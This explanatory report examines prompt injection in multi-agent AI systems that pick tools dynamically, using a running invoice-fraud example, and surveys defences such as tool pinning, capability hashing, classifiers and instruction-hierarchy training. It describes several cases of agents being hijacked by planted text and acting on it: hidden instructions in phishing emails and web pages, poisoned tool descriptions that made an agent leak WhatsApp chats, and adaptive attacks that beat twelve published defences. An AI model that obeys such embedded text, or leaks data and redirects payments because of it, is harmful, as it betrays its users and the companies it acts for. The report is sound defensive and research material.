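# Auditing, determinism and prompt-injection defence in multi-agent systems that select tools dynamically

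## How agents call tools and how hidden instructions reach them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can call tools and read their results. The model itself only produces text, but the loop lets that text start a web search, change a database record or send money. Many companies now run several agents together, with one splitting up a task and handing the parts to others. Many of these systems also choose their tools at run time from a catalogue that changes.

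This design lets outsiders influence what an agent does. An agent that reads email reads whatever anyone sends it, and the model may follow an instruction in a message as readily as one from its user. This weakness is called prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Failures can also be hard to reproduce, because a model can give different answers to the same input. And a company whose agents move money has to be able to explain, perhaps months later, why an agent made a given payment.

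### One turn of the loop

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It manages prompts, tool access and the flow of execution, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides one pass through the loop into six steps, two of them optional.

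The harness first builds a prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, and the names and descriptions of the available tools. Some harnesses then fetch relevant documents from a database and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The model may write out some reasoning before it emits a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as `create_payment(supplier, account, amount)` with the values filled in. The harness parses that text, runs the function with credentials it holds, and appends the result to the prompt. The loop repeats with the longer prompt until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

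So ordinary code, rather than the model, accesses the mailbox or the bank, acting on text the model produced. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this makes the harness a natural place to check, log or block a call. But the results of earlier calls usually stay in the prompt for later steps, so text from the second tool call can still affect the ninth.

In a multi-agent system, a call can also start another agent. An orchestrator is an agent that delegates parts of a task, and a sub-agent is one that receives them. The orchestrator uses a sub-agent much like a tool, sending it a task description and getting text back. The sub-agent runs its own loop, with its own prompt and tools, and may have sub-agents of its own.

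Tools often reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server. The harness requests the list of tools from the server and passes their names, descriptions and argument formats to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the call to the server. Because the harness receives the list at run time, new tools can appear without any change to the agent's code. Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, with combined powers that no single vendor has examined. The model also reads the tool descriptions, which gives attackers another way to reach it.

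### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose a company has an orchestrator with three sub-agents, and a user asks the orchestrator to pay an invoice that arrived by email. A line in the email gives a new bank account for the supplier.

| Agent | What it can do | What it reads | Who can influence that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Give tasks to the three sub-agents | The user's request and the sub-agents' reports | The user, and anyone whose words a report repeats |
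| Mail agent | Search and open messages | Emails and attachments | Anyone with the company's email address |
| Supplier-records agent | Look up and change supplier details | The company's own records | Staff, and any agent with permission to change a record |
| Payments agent | Create a payment | The orchestrator's order | Anyone who has influenced the orchestrator |

Wang and colleagues treat the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, because tool results come from an environment the agent does not control. Retrieved documents and training data fall in between, since most researchers trust them but some study attacks through them. By that scheme, only the user's request and the developers' prompts deserve trust here, and the supplier records are as reliable as the last person or program to edit them.

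The orchestrator requests the invoice amount and payment details from the mail agent. The mail agent's harness opens the message and puts its full text, including the planted line, into the agent's prompt. The agent's report includes the new account number because the orchestrator requested payment details. The orchestrator then has the supplier-records agent look up the account on file. The two numbers differ, but the email has already given a reason for the difference. If the orchestrator's model treats that reason as valid, the orchestrator will have the record changed and send the payments agent an order with the new number. Every tool will have worked as its programmers intended, yet the payments agent will receive a well-formed order with no sign that the number came from a stranger.

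An attacker can write such a line as a command telling whatever software reads the mail to change the record and pay, or as a false statement that the supplier has changed banks. Honest suppliers send similar statements when they really do change banks. Only the command is prompt injection in the strict sense. The false statement could mislead even a system that never obeys commands in emails, because the system needs an account number to pay an invoice and may take the one in the email.

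Human clerks already face this fraud. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* summarises guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which says criminals often pose as a supplier to redirect payments or alter bank details. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and pressed its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000, using a fabricated invoice and a forwarded thread as support. These messages were meant to deceive people, but an agent that handles the same mailbox will receive them too.

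### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A model processes its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. Harnesses mark where the user's request ends and a tool result begins, but these marks are part of the same sequence. The model tends to follow them because of its training, but no mechanism enforces them. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs of different trust levels.

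Databases had a related problem, and programmers found a reliable fix. If a program builds a query by pasting a customer's input into a line of SQL, the language of database queries, an attacker can type SQL syntax into the form and change what the query does. A prepared statement prevents this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the value, for instance `SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`. The database parses this text and sets the structure of the query. It then takes in the value as a string of characters and never parses it as SQL, so any SQL keywords the customer types can't change the query.

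The cure for SQL injection relies on SQL having a formal grammar that separates values from commands. English has no such grammar. If an email asks for payment to a certain account, the request is only content when the user wants a summary of the email, but it is close to an instruction when the user wants the agent to do what the supplier asks. A parser cannot distinguish the two cases because the words are the same and only the authority behind them differs. Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore instructions in documents, because people use agents to act on what documents ask for.

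The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells designers to assume that a system built on a language model is "inherently confusable" and to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Developers train models to tell instructions from data and build detectors for planted text, but the news site The Record reports that the agency sees these methods as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

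This argument applies to the model and is weaker for the system around it. Code that checks each payment against a list of approved accounts will refuse a payment to any other account, whatever the model outputs. The difficulty is writing such rules without also blocking payments the company wants to make.

### Leaks, unwanted actions and the three capabilities

In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker plants it in a web page, a document or an email, and the system reads it later while working for somebody else. The invoice is an indirect injection. The attacker has no account on the company's system, and the victim is a user who made an honest request. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with direct injection and 20 with indirect. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting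 AI email agents and tools*, by the email-security company Sublime Security, uses the terms differently. It uses "direct" for emails that try to make an agent act and "indirect" for hidden text that tries to fool a security filter. Under the common definitions, both are indirect.

An attacker may want to steal information or to make an agent take some action. Willison lists three capabilities that together create a risk of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which in 2025 let an agent read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes that outsiders may be able to see). An attacker could file an issue containing instructions to copy private material into a pull request.

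Removing any one of the three capabilities stops a leak of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum therefore discusses a rule that no agent may have all three at once. In its example, an email agent could process mail only from trusted senders, have narrower access to the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful. In a multi-agent system, the rule also has to cover the agents jointly, because one that reads strangers' mail can pass text to another that sends messages out.

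Other harms require fewer conditions. The misdirected invoice payment requires only untrusted content and a tool that can move money, so keeping private data away from a payments agent does not make a redirected payment less likely. Deleting messages or corrupting a supplier record does not require a channel to the outside either. Untrusted content alone can produce a false answer, which a person may then act on. The NCSC's yardstick, under which the designer assumes the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools, suits these cases better. Research has also concentrated on actions. The goal was to compromise what the system does in 30 of the 37 attack papers, mostly by hijacking its actions or aims, and the goal was to extract confidential data in only four.

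### Attack success and utility

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used benchmark for comparing systems. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, and contains 97 user tasks with working tools. One banking task, for example, is to pay a bill stored in a file. For the security tests, AgentDojo pairs each user task with each of several attacker goals in the same environment, which yields 629 combinations, and puts the attacker's text where a tool will return it during the task. Ordinary code then checks whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker in the simulation.

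Two figures come out of this:

- Attack success rate is the number of attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal, divided by the number of attacked runs.
- Utility is the number of user tasks that the agent completes, divided by the number it attempts. Researchers measure it without an attack and again with one under way.

Neither figure means much without the other. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. An agent too weak to carry out the attacker's plan also looks secure, but that protection disappears when a stronger model replaces it. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that some achieved security by refusing early, which made the agent unusable for complex tasks. They also object that existing benchmarks mostly contain tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. Such tasks favour defences that shut out whatever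 the agent reads while working, even though some tasks, such as paying an invoice from an email, depend on that information.

A low attack success rate can also mislead, because the attacker may try more than once. Willison is rightly scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of fourteen succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better than that.

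### Attacks seen in 2026

Most of what is known about prompt injection comes from researchers who attacked systems themselves. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* acknowledges this and explains that criminals have little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint nevertheless found tools on underground forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the finding to July and notes that Proofpoint had not established that the tools were widely used.

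The same month, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on websites that tried to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The original research is a report of the same title by Zscaler, a security company. One site posed as documentation for a software library. Text hidden from human visitors and metadata meant for search engines presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox on 26 models, with no spending limit so as to show the greatest possible exposure. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models paid. The report doesn't give the rate at which they paid over repeated runs, or identify any agent outside the test that paid. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the fee, possibly from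 earlier frauds.

The second site in Zscaler's tests imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that described the site as the authoritative address. For this test, the researchers removed the payment tool and asked the models only which addresses to trust. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources without the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. No model accepted it when the prompt included the official site. This is mildly encouraging for the invoice case, because the agents could use the supplier's existing record as a similar reference, provided they check it before anyone overwrites it.

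In October attackers turned to email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October and that closely resembles the invoice example. The messages carried false invoices for around $88,000, appeared to come from the target company's founders or chief executive, and went mostly to financial controllers. Hidden text contained instructions for any agent reading the mail to forward the message, with its PDF, to an address at the target company that looked like one for accounts payable. Sublime Security's site lists its own report on the campaign under 26 October.

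That request requires neither private data nor a message to anyone outside the company. A rule that let the agent write only to colleagues would have permitted it, and the false invoice would then have reached its next reader from inside the company. Trent does not report any agent that complied. When Sublime Security tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it.

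The Zscaler and Sublime Security findings show that criminals are attempting prompt injection, but not how often they succeed. In May, an attacker induced the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankrbot to transfer tokens worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), though that attack depended on one agent relaying text to another.

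### Security, repeatability and proof

Attack tests, or an analysis of what the surrounding code permits, can help a company judge whether an attacker could redirect the payments its agents make. Repeatability is a separate property, because a system that behaves the same way every time might still send the money to the wrong account every time. If its behaviour varies, it might pass a test on Monday and fail on the same email on Tuesday. Neither resistance to attack nor repeatability guarantees that anyone can later prove what happened. If a payment does go to the wrong account, an auditor will want to know which message supplied the account number, which agents passed it on, what the supplier record contained at that moment, and whether a person approved the change. The company can answer only if its software recorded those facts at the time, in a form that nobody could alter undetected.

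## Choosing tools from a changing catalogue

Each sub-agent in the invoice example has only a few tools, so its harness can put every description into the prompt. Other systems have far more tools. In the July announcement of the current version of MCP, Tina Schuchman of Microsoft credited the protocol with letting the company's agent platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A harness with a large catalogue cannot include every description, since ten thousand descriptions of 500 characters each would add five million characters to the prompt on every turn of the loop. It therefore searches the catalogue first and shows the model only the tools that seem relevant.

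### From the catalogue to one tool

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, divide the process into retrieval and selection. The retriever is a program that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does this for the task description q and for each tool document d, which contains the tool's name, description and interface details. Each tool then gets a score:

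`score(d) = Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))`

Here `f_q` and `f_d` are the encoders for tasks and for tools, and `Sim` measures how close two embeddings are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. The harness keeps the k tools with the highest scores. Shi and colleagues mostly used k = 5. In the selection step, the harness builds a prompt from the task and the names and descriptions of these tools, and the model replies with one tool's name.

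Suppose the orchestrator needs a tool to check that a bank account belongs to a supplier. The retriever might return a records lookup, a tool that validates the format of account numbers, and three outside verification services. The retriever and the model choose based on what each publisher wrote about its own product, without first running the tools or inspecting their code.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can write |
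|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | The harness collects tool definitions | The name, description and argument format of any tool the outsider publishes |
| Ranking | The retriever scores each tool against the task | The description, and any phrase from an email that the orchestrator copied into the task |
| Shortlist | The harness puts the top k tools in the prompt | The full description of any outside tool that ranked high enough |
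| Pick | The model names a tool and fills in its arguments | Nothing directly, but the model has just read the outsider's text |

Tool selection works well when nobody interferes. GPT-4o picked a suitable tool in every trial on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, and in 98% of trials on ToolBench, which has 9,650. But even descriptions written in good faith can mislead an agent. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a shopping site with a tool named `finalizeCart`. An agent whose user only wants to look over the cart might call it and complete the purchase.

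### Descriptions written to win the ranking

Shi and colleagues designed an attack that adds one malicious tool to the catalogue and gets agents to choose it for a certain kind of task. The attacker cannot see the catalogue, the retriever, the model or the value of k, and cannot send the system test queries. Instead, the attacker uses other models to build a stand-in for the whole selection process, then adjusts the tool's description until the stand-in selects the malicious tool. Part of the description resembles users' requests, which raises its similarity score, and the rest influences the model's choice among the shortlisted tools.

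The researchers tested seven tasks on each benchmark, with 100 phrasings of each task, and used two methods to write the planted tool's description. On ToolBench, the single planted tool made the shortlist in 95% of trials with one method and 97% with the other. GPT-4o chose it in about 85% of ToolBench trials with either method, and in 96% and 92% of MetaTool trials. Across all eight models and both benchmarks, the lowest selection rate was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

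Both parts of the description matter. In a test on one task, the model selected the tool 99% of the time when it had the complete description. Without the part meant for the model, the tool still made every shortlist but was selected only 5% of the time. A plain command to select the tool succeeded in 4% of trials on MetaTool. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results of such commands to the retriever, which rarely shortlists tools described this way. Shortening the shortlist does not help much. Even when it held only one tool (k = 1), one version of the attack took that place in 89% of trials.

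The defences tested also did badly. Two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions failed to stop the attack, and the better of two detectors of unnatural text missed 86% of the descriptions generated by one of the attack methods. This is not very surprising, since fluent text that oversells a tool looks much like ordinary marketing.

All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer models may well be harder to manipulate. But the retriever only measures similarity, so it will rank a tool highly if its description closely matches the task, regardless of the model. In the invoice case, an attacker who got a fake verification service selected would receive the account number and could confirm a fraudulent one.

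### Instructions inside a description

A tool's description can also contain instructions to the agent that are unrelated to the tool. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, publicised this weakness in MCP in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025 and named it tool poisoning.

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated an attack six days later. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The description of the fact tool contained instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and included the user's chat history, without ever calling the fact tool. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the agent read the tool's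 description as part of its prompt.

The user had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and only part of the text. So a person's approval protects the payment only if they can see and check what the agent is about to do.

In another experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and put the instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. The agent still leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the text and found this route somewhat harder. They suggest that models may have learned to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a stranger who can edit a tool description is a greater risk to a company than one who can send it email. Invariant Labs reported no success rates, so the experiments show only that both routes can work.

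The tianpan.co blog post *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026) cites an analysis that found poisoned descriptions on roughly 5.5% of the MCP servers surveyed. Each server counts equally in that figure, regardless of how much it is used, so the share of agents exposed could be much lower or higher.

### Definitions that change after approval

The fact tool had a harmless description when the user installed it. The second time the server started, it switched to the malicious description, and the user got no warning. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Some MCP clients (the parts of harnesses that talk to servers) showed users the original description, but Invariant Labs found that they did not report later changes.

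In June, Microsoft (2026) described how this could happen to an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent can read the approved supplier list and the company's mail, and it uses a third-party MCP server to check bank details. The finance team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. A developer later updates the server, leaving the tool's name and summary unchanged, but the tool's description now includes an instruction to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next bank-details check.

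An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent sends the invoice data to the server, which passes it to the attacker and returns a plausible result. Each action is within the agent's permissions, so the attack may not trigger an alert. Microsoft reports that such techniques were used against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no victims and gives no numbers.

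The US National Security Agency found the same weakness in approval processes. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that a server a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval. This can happen innocently, because the server's developers may keep improving it in the background.

### Tools supplied by web pages

WebMCP extends the idea to websites. A page's code registers tools with the browser, and an agent in the browser can call them, often while logged in as the user. The catalogue can therefore change whenever the agent opens a page.

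Chrome for Developers (2026) warned agent builders in June about two kinds of attack. A malicious site can hide instructions in its tools' names, parameters or descriptions, and a trustworthy site can return instructions that someone else wrote, for instance in a user comment. The guidance recommends limits in ordinary code in addition to the model's own resistance to these attacks. Agents should interact only with sites relevant to the task, reject overlong tool results, and ask the user to confirm actions.

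Builders should also assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations (short labels in the definition) clearly state otherwise. That exception is too lenient for an unknown site, because the site's operator writes both the description and the annotations.

A companion guide for websites, also by Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends marking tools that return outside content and tools that take consequential actions, such as transferring money. It also suggests limiting each tool description to 500 characters. These measures help honest site owners cooperate with careful agents.

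A company could not review every website in advance. Suppose the orchestrator sends a browsing agent to the supplier's site to confirm the new account, but uses the link in the fraudulent email. The link leads to an imitation site, which could offer a tool that falsely confirms the bank details.

### What MCP and its registry require

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The list must not differ between connections, though it may depend on the caller's credentials. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when the list changes, but this is a recommendation, and a malicious server can ignore it. Clients should let a person refuse tool calls and show which tools the model can use. The specification's rules on tools do not require anyone to sign a definition, pin it to an approved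 version, or ask the user again after it changes.

Two servers may also offer tools with the same name. The specification advises clients to add a prefix to the tool's name that identifies the server. It warns against using the name the server reports for itself, because another server could report the same one. The NSA describes attackers who exploited such name collisions to make systems load the attackers' code.

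Tool definitions can include annotations that label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explained in March, a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They advise using annotations to improve prompts and warnings, and relying on network controls or sandboxing for guarantees. They concede that most clients trust a server simply because it has been installed.

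Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the project's official public directory of servers, which is still a preview. The registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, so a stranger cannot publish under a bank's domain. It leaves security scanning to the services that host the software and the marketplaces that copy its listings. The project removes malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and it advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A listing is therefore evidence of little more than who published the server.

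Publishers cannot alter the registry's record of a released version and must submit a new version for every update, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. An example in the documentation shows that the record for one package format, MCPB, also includes a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two files that have the same hash.

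Remote servers get much less protection. StackOne, an integration company, explains that the publisher only has to host the server at an address on the verified domain. A client that pins version 1.0 of such a server pins only the address, and still receives whatever tool descriptions the live server sends.

### Approved lists, pinned definitions and fewer tools

Since the protocol leaves these controls to its users, a company has to add its own. Microsoft recommends keeping a list of approved publishers and servers, naming an owner for each third-party server, and switching on tools individually instead of enabling everything a server offers. The NSA suggests running servers locally where possible, keeping an internal registry, and recording the version and patch history of every tool. An internal registry blocks the route that Shi and colleagues used, because an outsider can no longer enter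 the catalogue just by publishing a tool, but an approved publisher can still change a tool already in the registry.

With pinning, the harness stores the exact tool definition that a reviewer approved and compares it with what the server sends later. If they differ, the harness withholds the tool until somebody approves the new text. Microsoft argues that companies should review a changed description as strictly as a changed system prompt, because the model reads both as part of its instructions.

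Signatures are useful alongside pinning but do not replace it. The NSA recommends adding them to MCP messages because the protocol relies on an encrypted connection and does not check that a message is intact. A valid signature proves that the holder of the publisher's key signed the definition and that nobody altered it afterwards. In Microsoft's scenario, though, the malicious update came from a developer of the server, who might have been able to sign it properly. A harness that accepted any signed update would then have accepted the malicious one.

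If a server changes its descriptions every week, reviewers who must approve each change may start to approve it without reading it. They will do better if the harness shows them exactly which words changed, and if the company avoids servers that change their descriptions for no good reason.

A harness can also offer fewer tools at each step. While the mail agent reads an invoice, it only needs to search and open messages. Ordinary code can fix the list of tools in advance, so no tool description can add to it. Limiting the tools this way would have prevented the WhatsApp attack if it had kept the fact tool and the messaging tool out of the same prompt.

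Banks and their suppliers have started to write these measures into shared designs. FINOS's *Tool selection, parameter, and sequencing manipulation*, an entry in a catalogue of threats for multi-agent systems, pairs this threat with rules on which agents may use which tools and with a record of each selection. Fixed lists require somebody to foresee the steps, so an orchestrator that meets an unusual request may lack a tool it legitimately needs. Dynamic selection exists largely to avoid that problem.

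### A hash of everything an agent can do

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends pinning from one tool to an agent's whole set of tools. It distinguishes tool definitions, which determine what actions an agent can take, from conversations, emails and user requests, which influence which of those actions it takes. The model cannot reliably keep the two apart, but the code around it can. Capabilities change rarely, unlike the text an agent reads, so each change to them can require approval.

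Zhou represents each tool i by four items: its identifier, its version, a hash `h_i` of its code, and its permissions `P_i`. The harness arranges these in canonical form, meaning a fixed order and format, so that the same set of tools always produces the same bytes. It then computes one hash of the whole list:

`H = SHA-256(canonical({(id_i, version_i, h_i, P_i)}))`

Whoever has the authority to approve the agent's tools puts this value in a signed certificate. When the agent later requests a credential, such as a database password, a verifier outside the model recomputes the hash from the tools the agent then has. If the two values differ, the verifier refuses the request. It also checks that the certificate's signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked the certificate, and that it permits access to a credential that sensitive. The basic version takes about 97 microseconds, which is negligible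 compared with a model call.

Suppose the supplier-records agent has a certificate for two tools:

```
find_supplier     version 2.1   code hash A   read supplier records
update_supplier   version 1.4   code hash B   change supplier records
```

An outside server then adds a third, and the agent's harness picks it up automatically:

```
verify_bank_details   version 1.0   schema hash C   send account numbers outside
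```

The orchestrator instructs the agent to check the new account number from the email. Before the agent can open the supplier database, the verifier hashes the three lines and gets a value that does not match the certificate, so it refuses access. Nothing the model outputs can change that decision. Someone at the company has to decide whether to issue a new certificate. The verifier would also refuse access if the agent still had two tools but the code of `update_supplier` had changed under the same version number.

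Refusal also denies the agent the harmless `find_supplier` until the company resolves the mismatch. Keeping unapproved tools out of the agent's set would be less disruptive, because the hash would stay the same and work could continue. For an agent with a retriever, the certificate should cover the whole catalogue it may choose from, because a hash of only the current shortlist would change with almost every task.

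Zhou tested the full system, which also records what agents send one another and uses replay to check which model ran. In chains of 5 to 20 agents, it detected all seven attacks as they happened, with no false alarms. Zhou also defined the attacks, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but is weaker evidence that it would detect attackers who look for gaps in it.

Zhou's scheme may not detect changes to a tool's description. For open-source tools, it hashes the source code, which often includes the description. The agent's owner cannot see the code of closed-source tools, so for these the scheme hashes only the name, version and API schema. If that schema omits the free-text description, an attacker could change the description, as in Microsoft's scenario, without changing the hash. A company can close this gap by hashing the complete definition that its harness shows to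 the model.

A matching hash also shows only that a tool is the one somebody approved. If the reviewer missed a hidden instruction in `verify_bank_details`, every later check would succeed with the instruction still there. The hash does not cover what the agent reads, so the supplier-records agent could still call `update_supplier` with the fraudster's account number, even with its two original tools and a valid certificate. Preventing that requires checking the call's arguments.

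Remote services are harder to verify. The operator of `verify_bank_details` could change the program, sell the business or lose control of the server while the tool's name, version, description and schema stay the same. The tool might then start confirming fraudulent accounts, and the company's hash would still match. The company can either run the service on its own machines and hash the code, or treat the service's answers as untrusted content, like the email that supplied the account number.

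## Training and filters against injected instructions

Pinned tool definitions don't stop instructions injected into the email itself, which the mail agent has to read. Developers have therefore tried to train models to ignore such instructions, or to detect them before a model reads the text. Most of these defences did very well in their first tests, but in October 2025 researchers broke twelve of them. Models in 2026 are much harder to redirect, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

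### Training a model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise the developer's system prompt over the user's request, and both over tool results. The training data consists of prompts in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one, paired with the desired responses. The trained model runs at the same speed and price as before. The model's developer pays for the training, and users are worse off if the model becomes reluctant to follow legitimate instructions in a document. The published methods StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on generated examples of injection attacks.

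The ranking only works if the harness labels each source correctly. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's accounts and files, on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The study ran 169 attacks against each of five models from early 2026, and 10.7% to 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks through group chats succeeded every time. One likely reason is that a harness can pass a stranger's chat message to the model in a role meant for instructions.

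The payments agent has the same problem. It receives the orchestrator's instruction as a user request, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would give the fraudulent account number high priority.

### Marking, repeating, screening and stripping

A harness can also change the prompt. With Spotlighting, it adds marks that separate trusted from untrusted text and explains them in an instruction. Some versions encode the untrusted text, for instance in Base64, so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. The marks add a few tokens. Encoding adds more, and weaker models misread the encoded text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following the request, which adds only as many tokens as the request contains.

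A classifier scores how likely a tool result is to contain an injection, and the harness blocks any result that scores above a threshold. Many classifiers are small models, trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, and their size makes them quick to run. Blocking legitimate content is a bigger drawback than the running time. If a company receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review 100 emails a day even when there are no attacks.

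Data Sentinel and MELON are more elaborate detectors that look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, the harness treats the text as an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's task with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results. The second run roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

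A stripping filter removes suspected instructions from the tool result and returns the rest, so the agent can still use the remainder of an email that a classifier would have blocked. Some filters use another language model to find the passages to remove. Wang and colleagues consider this promising but note the extra computation. Invoices are hard to filter because "pay the new account" is both an instruction and information the task may need, and a false statement that the supplier has changed banks contains no command to remove.

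A classifier can also examine what the agent is about to do. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed tool call, then labels the call safe or unsafe. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% but also lowered utility by 2.8 percentage points.

An early version of StepGuard blocked too many harmless calls. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight in training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was getting wrong more often. This adjustment raised utility by up to 6.7 points and attack success by only 0.3, compared with the same training without it. But the tests used existing attacks that had not been adapted to StepGuard.

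### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

A static test uses a fixed set of attack texts, often written before the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Security engineers normally assume this kind of attacker, because a defence that relies on a secret design will fail once the design leaks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended system, kept the best and revised them. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. For each defence, they chose the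 attack method they thought most likely to work.

Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Approach | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
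| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The other two defended against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers, and they also failed. By contrast, static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

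The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tests differed. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, when the defence was a classifier, its confidence score, which a fraudster emailing an invoice would rarely see. But the human attackers had limited information and feedback, and they still broke every defence they faced. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

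Classifiers failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many legitimate emails. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

Some weaknesses were visible even without adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks of existing attacks. Despite its instruction hierarchy, the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 for attack success, where 1 is the worst score. The paper also cites a detector that had a perfect score on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on a different one. A simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

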